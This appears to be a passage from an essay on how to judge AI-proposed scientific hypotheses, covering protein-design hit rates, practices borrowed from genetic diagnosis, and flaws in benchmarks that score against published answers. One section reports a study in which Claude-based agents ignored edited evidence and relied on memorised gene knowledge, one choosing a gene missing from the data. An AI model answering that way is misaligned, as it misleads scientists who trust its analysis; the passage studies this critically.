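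A low success rate is also less of a problem when tests are quick. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five different targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so neither the hits nor the misses can be attributed to GPT-6.2 alone. UA.News, summarising a *Nature* news report that month, put the share of designs that bound at about 11%. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 26 designs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, whereas running 26 clinical trials to find one useful drug would be impractical.

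A laboratory that can test every design also avoids most of the problems with open and untested proposals. It doesn't have to choose which designs look promising, and hardly any outcomes are missing after a month or so. If 11 of 100 designs bind, the 95% interval for the true rate is 6 to 19%. The laboratory could then check whether the model's stated confidence in the designs predicted which ones bound, and adjust that confidence for the next batch.

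When a claim takes years to confirm, the result arrives too late to help judge the model that made it. OpenAI already had newer models by the time the Boston study appeared. If confirmation takes ten years, hospitals and drug companies will always be judging current systems by the record of obsolete ones. They can test a new system on claims in the same field that can be checked quickly, such as effects on cells, but a system that predicts those effects well may still predict patient outcomes poorly.

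Differences in how long testing takes also distort comparisons between fields. Suppose one system proposes 100 protein designs and another proposes 100 new drugs, and 11 of each will eventually be shown to work. After a year, the first has 11 confirmed successes and the second probably has none. A table of AI discoveries by field would put protein design far ahead, even though the two systems were equally accurate.

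### Lessons that carry over from diagnosis

Diagnosis is a good setting for learning to judge hypotheses, partly because geneticists have a bounded list of candidates, a shared scale for weighing evidence, and certified laboratories that can repeat the key measurement. Most scientists lack these advantages.

Several practices from diagnosis work without any of these. A team in any field can record every proposal with a date and a probability, and count open proposals separately from refuted ones. It can ask reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the system's, a practice that the experiments on anchoring support. It can also test a random sample of the proposals that looked weak, which would have helped in the leukaemia study. Experts selected the five drugs in that study, so the three successes reflect their judgement as well as the system's. Testing five more drugs,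 chosen at random from those the experts passed over, would have begun to show how much the experts added.

A team needs a bounded list of candidates to calculate how often a random guess would be right, or to confirm a proposal by ruling out the alternatives. Scientists can sometimes create such a list. King describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. It started from an explicit set of competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each one after every result. Drug repurposing is also fairly close to diagnosis, because there is a finite list of existing drugs and a standard way to test them on cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both *Nature* papers mostly tested simple hypotheses of this kind. The assistants' success may therefore be weak evidence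 of how well they would do on questions where nobody can list the possible answers.

Before testing an AI-proposed hypothesis, a team can write down its main rivals and keep some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of. Suppose the team gives hypothesis A 40%, hypothesis B 30%, no effect 10%, and something else 20%. An experiment then rules out B and no effect. If the result was equally likely under A and "something else", the probability of A rises to 67%. Without the "something else" category, the team would have concluded that A was certain.

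People should add "no effect" to the list of hypotheses themselves, because language models rarely do. Bao and colleagues found that authors proposed that there was no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and that every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed it, none of the models did. A diagnostic system that always names a gene has a similar fault, and both faults produce many false leads.

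The *shared scale of evidence* is harder to replace. Under the ACMG/AMP rules, a geneticist knows in advance how much a de novo variant or a damaging prediction should count. No comparable rules exist for the claim that *CDO1* predicts a response to radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat's comparison with random genes is a partial substitute, since it measures how surprising a result is in that dataset, but it works only if the team sets the passing threshold beforehand. The 12-gene score passed one of the auditors' tests and failed the other, and a rule about which test mattered more would have produced a clear verdict.

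A team can also estimate the strength of a test directly, by asking how often a true hypothesis would pass it and how often a false one would. Suppose one in 20 proposed drugs would really help patients, and a cell experiment gives a positive result for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A drug that passes then has about a 30% chance of helping patients. These inputs are guesses, whereas geneticists have data from thousands of variants. But writing the guesses down lets others challenge them and makes it harder to describe a positive cell experiment as confirmation.

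Certified laboratories matter because they can find errors that the proposer would rather not find. In most sciences, the people who make a claim also run the first tests of it, as FutureHouse did with Robin. A second laboratory with no stake in the result could serve instead of a certified one, but it costs more and journals rarely require it. Physical experiments also depend on accurate measurement. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds, and note that critics later questioned how its products had been identified.

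Outsiders can cheaply repeat research done entirely on computers if the developers release enough of their code and records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in AI research itself. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An outside laboratory could rerun most of these systems but could not tell whether the published result was typical or the best of many attempts. Only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that their findings were new.

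### Benchmarks that treat a published paper as the answer

A patient's single-gene disease usually has one cause, so if a laboratory has correctly identified the gene, any other answer is wrong. Other phenomena can have several contributing causes, or several explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well. Many benchmarks for AI hypotheses nevertheless use the explanation in a published paper as the ground truth and score a proposal by how closely it matches.

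Suppose the evidence for each question supports three explanations equally well, but the paper used to score the answer gives only one. A system that picks one of the three at random would score 33% on average, while one that had memorised the papers would score 100%. Splitting the test by date guards against memorisation, but a system would still lose marks for giving either of the other two explanations.

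An AI system can lose marks for a correct analysis when the data don't support the published answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, examined BAISBench, a benchmark of 193 questions about discoveries from single-cell data. They found that a simple statistic could settle 22 of the questions from the data supplied, and that the data did not support the official answer to four of those 22.

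On the remaining 18 questions, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95% of the time, but they were also right 83% of the time without any data. To find out what the answers depended on, Zhang and Li edited the data files. In one version they removed the evidence for the official answer, and in another they reversed it so that a different answer became correct. The agents were correct on the original data and also responded properly to both changes only 41% of the time. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene *PECAM1* was missing from the data and chose it anyway.

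The agents were probably relying on what they already knew about famous genes. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The fixed answer key encouraged the wrong behaviour by giving zero to agents that followed the reversed evidence and full marks to those that ignored it. A scientist with a correct rival to a published theory would face much the same problem if graded against that theory.

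One alternative is to rank the published explanation alongside the others. For *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations and other expert reports, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen language models proposed hypotheses for each case, and another model compared the hypotheses in pairs, with the experts' original ones included anonymously. The experts' hypotheses ranked fourth out of 16, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4. They ranked second in safety investigations but ninth in social science, perhaps because physical evidence from an accident leaves less room for rival explanations.

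This method no longer marks down a rival hypothesis for differing from the answer key, but its scores depend on a judge's preferences instead. The judge was a language model, and Bao and colleagues found that such judges tend to rate AI-written hypotheses as more novel than human ones. The experts' fourth place therefore doesn't mean that they were wrong more often than the three models ranked above them.

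A better approach is to score a hypothesis by its predictions. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, turned mechanisms from published papers into equations. They generated artificial results by applying the equations to conditions, such as temperatures or doses, recorded in unrelated scientific datasets. An AI agent sees some of these results, with the telltale terms disguised, and proposes an explanation. A separate language model reads only that explanation and predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The score depends on how well those predictions match results the agent has not seen.

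A correct explanation in unfamiliar words can do well on this test. The paper's mechanism is certain to be the right answer, whether or not it is true in nature, because the researchers used it to generate the results. Xie and colleagues found a large gap between the agents' explanations and the mechanisms that produced the results. The test is limited because the language model may misinterpret an explanation, and because a mechanism that works in equations is simpler than one in a living cell.

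Scientists can apply the same principle to real proposals by looking for an experiment for which competing hypotheses predict different results. *CDO1* might itself strengthen the response to radiation in breast cancer cells, or it might just be more active in the basal-like subtype, which responds strongly for other reasons. Both explanations fit the correlation of 0.70, and a benchmark based on a paper that favoured one would mark the other as wrong. If researchers reduced the activity of *CDO1* in basal-like cells, the response would weaken under the first explanation and stay the same under the second.
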